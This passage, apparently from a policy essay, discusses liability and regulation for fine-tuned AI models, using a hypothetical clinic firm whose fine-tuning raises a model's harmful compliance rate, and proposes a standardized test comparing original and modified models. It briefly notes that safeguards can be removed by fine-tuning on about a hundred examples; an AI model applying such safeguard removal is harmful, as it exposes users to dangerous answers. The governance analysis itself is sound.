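- If the original rarely or never gives the dangerous answer, the clinic firm's modification is the likely cause and the firm is liable.
- If the original gives it about as often, the upstream developer is liable.
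- If the original sometimes gives it and the modification made it more common, both may be liable.

This division of responsibility is sensible, but it depends on somebody being able to run the original model. Once OpenAI retires GPT-4.1, neither the patient nor the clinic firm can run it, and any replies the firm saved might not include one to the request that caused the harm.

In principle, liability adjusts well to how much access each company has to the model. Hacker and Holweg argue that each company should do what is possible and reasonable given its control over the system. A court could expect the clinic firm to test its product, add a filter and respond to complaints, but not to repair weights it doesn't have. A court might also decide that a firm with the weights should have done more.

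But the clinic firm would learn what counted as reasonable only after a patient had sued someone. Court decisions also come slowly, and Williams and colleagues note that a claimant may struggle to prove that a developer was careless. The EU had planned a separate law to make claims over AI easier, but the Commission withdrew it.

Voluntary guidance could fill some of that gap by describing good practice in advance, and courts might use it to judge whether a firm took reasonable care. Williams and colleagues recommend that modifiers assess their model if they suspect they have increased its risk, but a firm with no such suspicion would not run an assessment. They also advise upstream developers to recommend tests for modified models and to warn customers whose changes appear to have increased risk. This advice is more useful here, because the clinic firm could run a recommended test without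 first suspecting a problem.

### The three-question filter

Williams and colleagues favour guidance first, together with duties on upstream developers once governments regulate them. If modified models still cause enough harm, they would add duties for some modifiers. They suggest choosing those modifiers with three questions:

1. Does the law already regulate the original model?
2. Has the modifier significantly altered the model's safeguards, either intentionally or knowingly?
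3. Does the modifier have other reasons to believe that the change could have created unacceptable risk?

The modifier has duties only if the answer to the first question is yes and the answer to at least one of the other two is also yes. It would then have to register and show either that the risk is acceptable or that it has added enough protection. The reasons in the third question could include a warning from the upstream developer, a large gain on tasks in high-risk fields, or heavy use of compute.

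The filter picks out risky modifications better than a compute threshold does. It would cover someone who removes a model's safeguards by training it on a hundred examples, and it would exclude most harmless products. It also doesn't demand knowledge that a modifier lacks, because it applies only to what the modifier intended, knew or had reason to believe.

But "knowingly" leaves out firms that never tested. Suppose two clinic firms fine-tune the same regulated model on similar notes, and each model's harmful compliance rate rises from 5 to 27 per cent. The first firm tests its model and finds the rise. If it goes ahead with the model, it has knowingly altered the safeguards and must register. The second firm doesn't test, has received no warning and has used very little compute, so it answers no to the second and third questions. It avoids the work of testing and registering, even though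 its product is just as risky.

The third question might cover the second firm if published research on harmless fine-tuning counts as a reason to believe there could be a problem. But that reading would also cover almost everyone who fine-tunes a regulated model, which the filter is meant to avoid.

A narrower change would include firms that could have discovered the damage by running a short, specified test. The upstream developer or the regulator could supply a few hundred prompts, more than enough to reveal a rise as large as this one, and the firm would send them to the original and modified models. The firm would only need to be able to send prompts to both models, but its provider would have to keep the original available and agree not to suspend the account for sending harmful requests.
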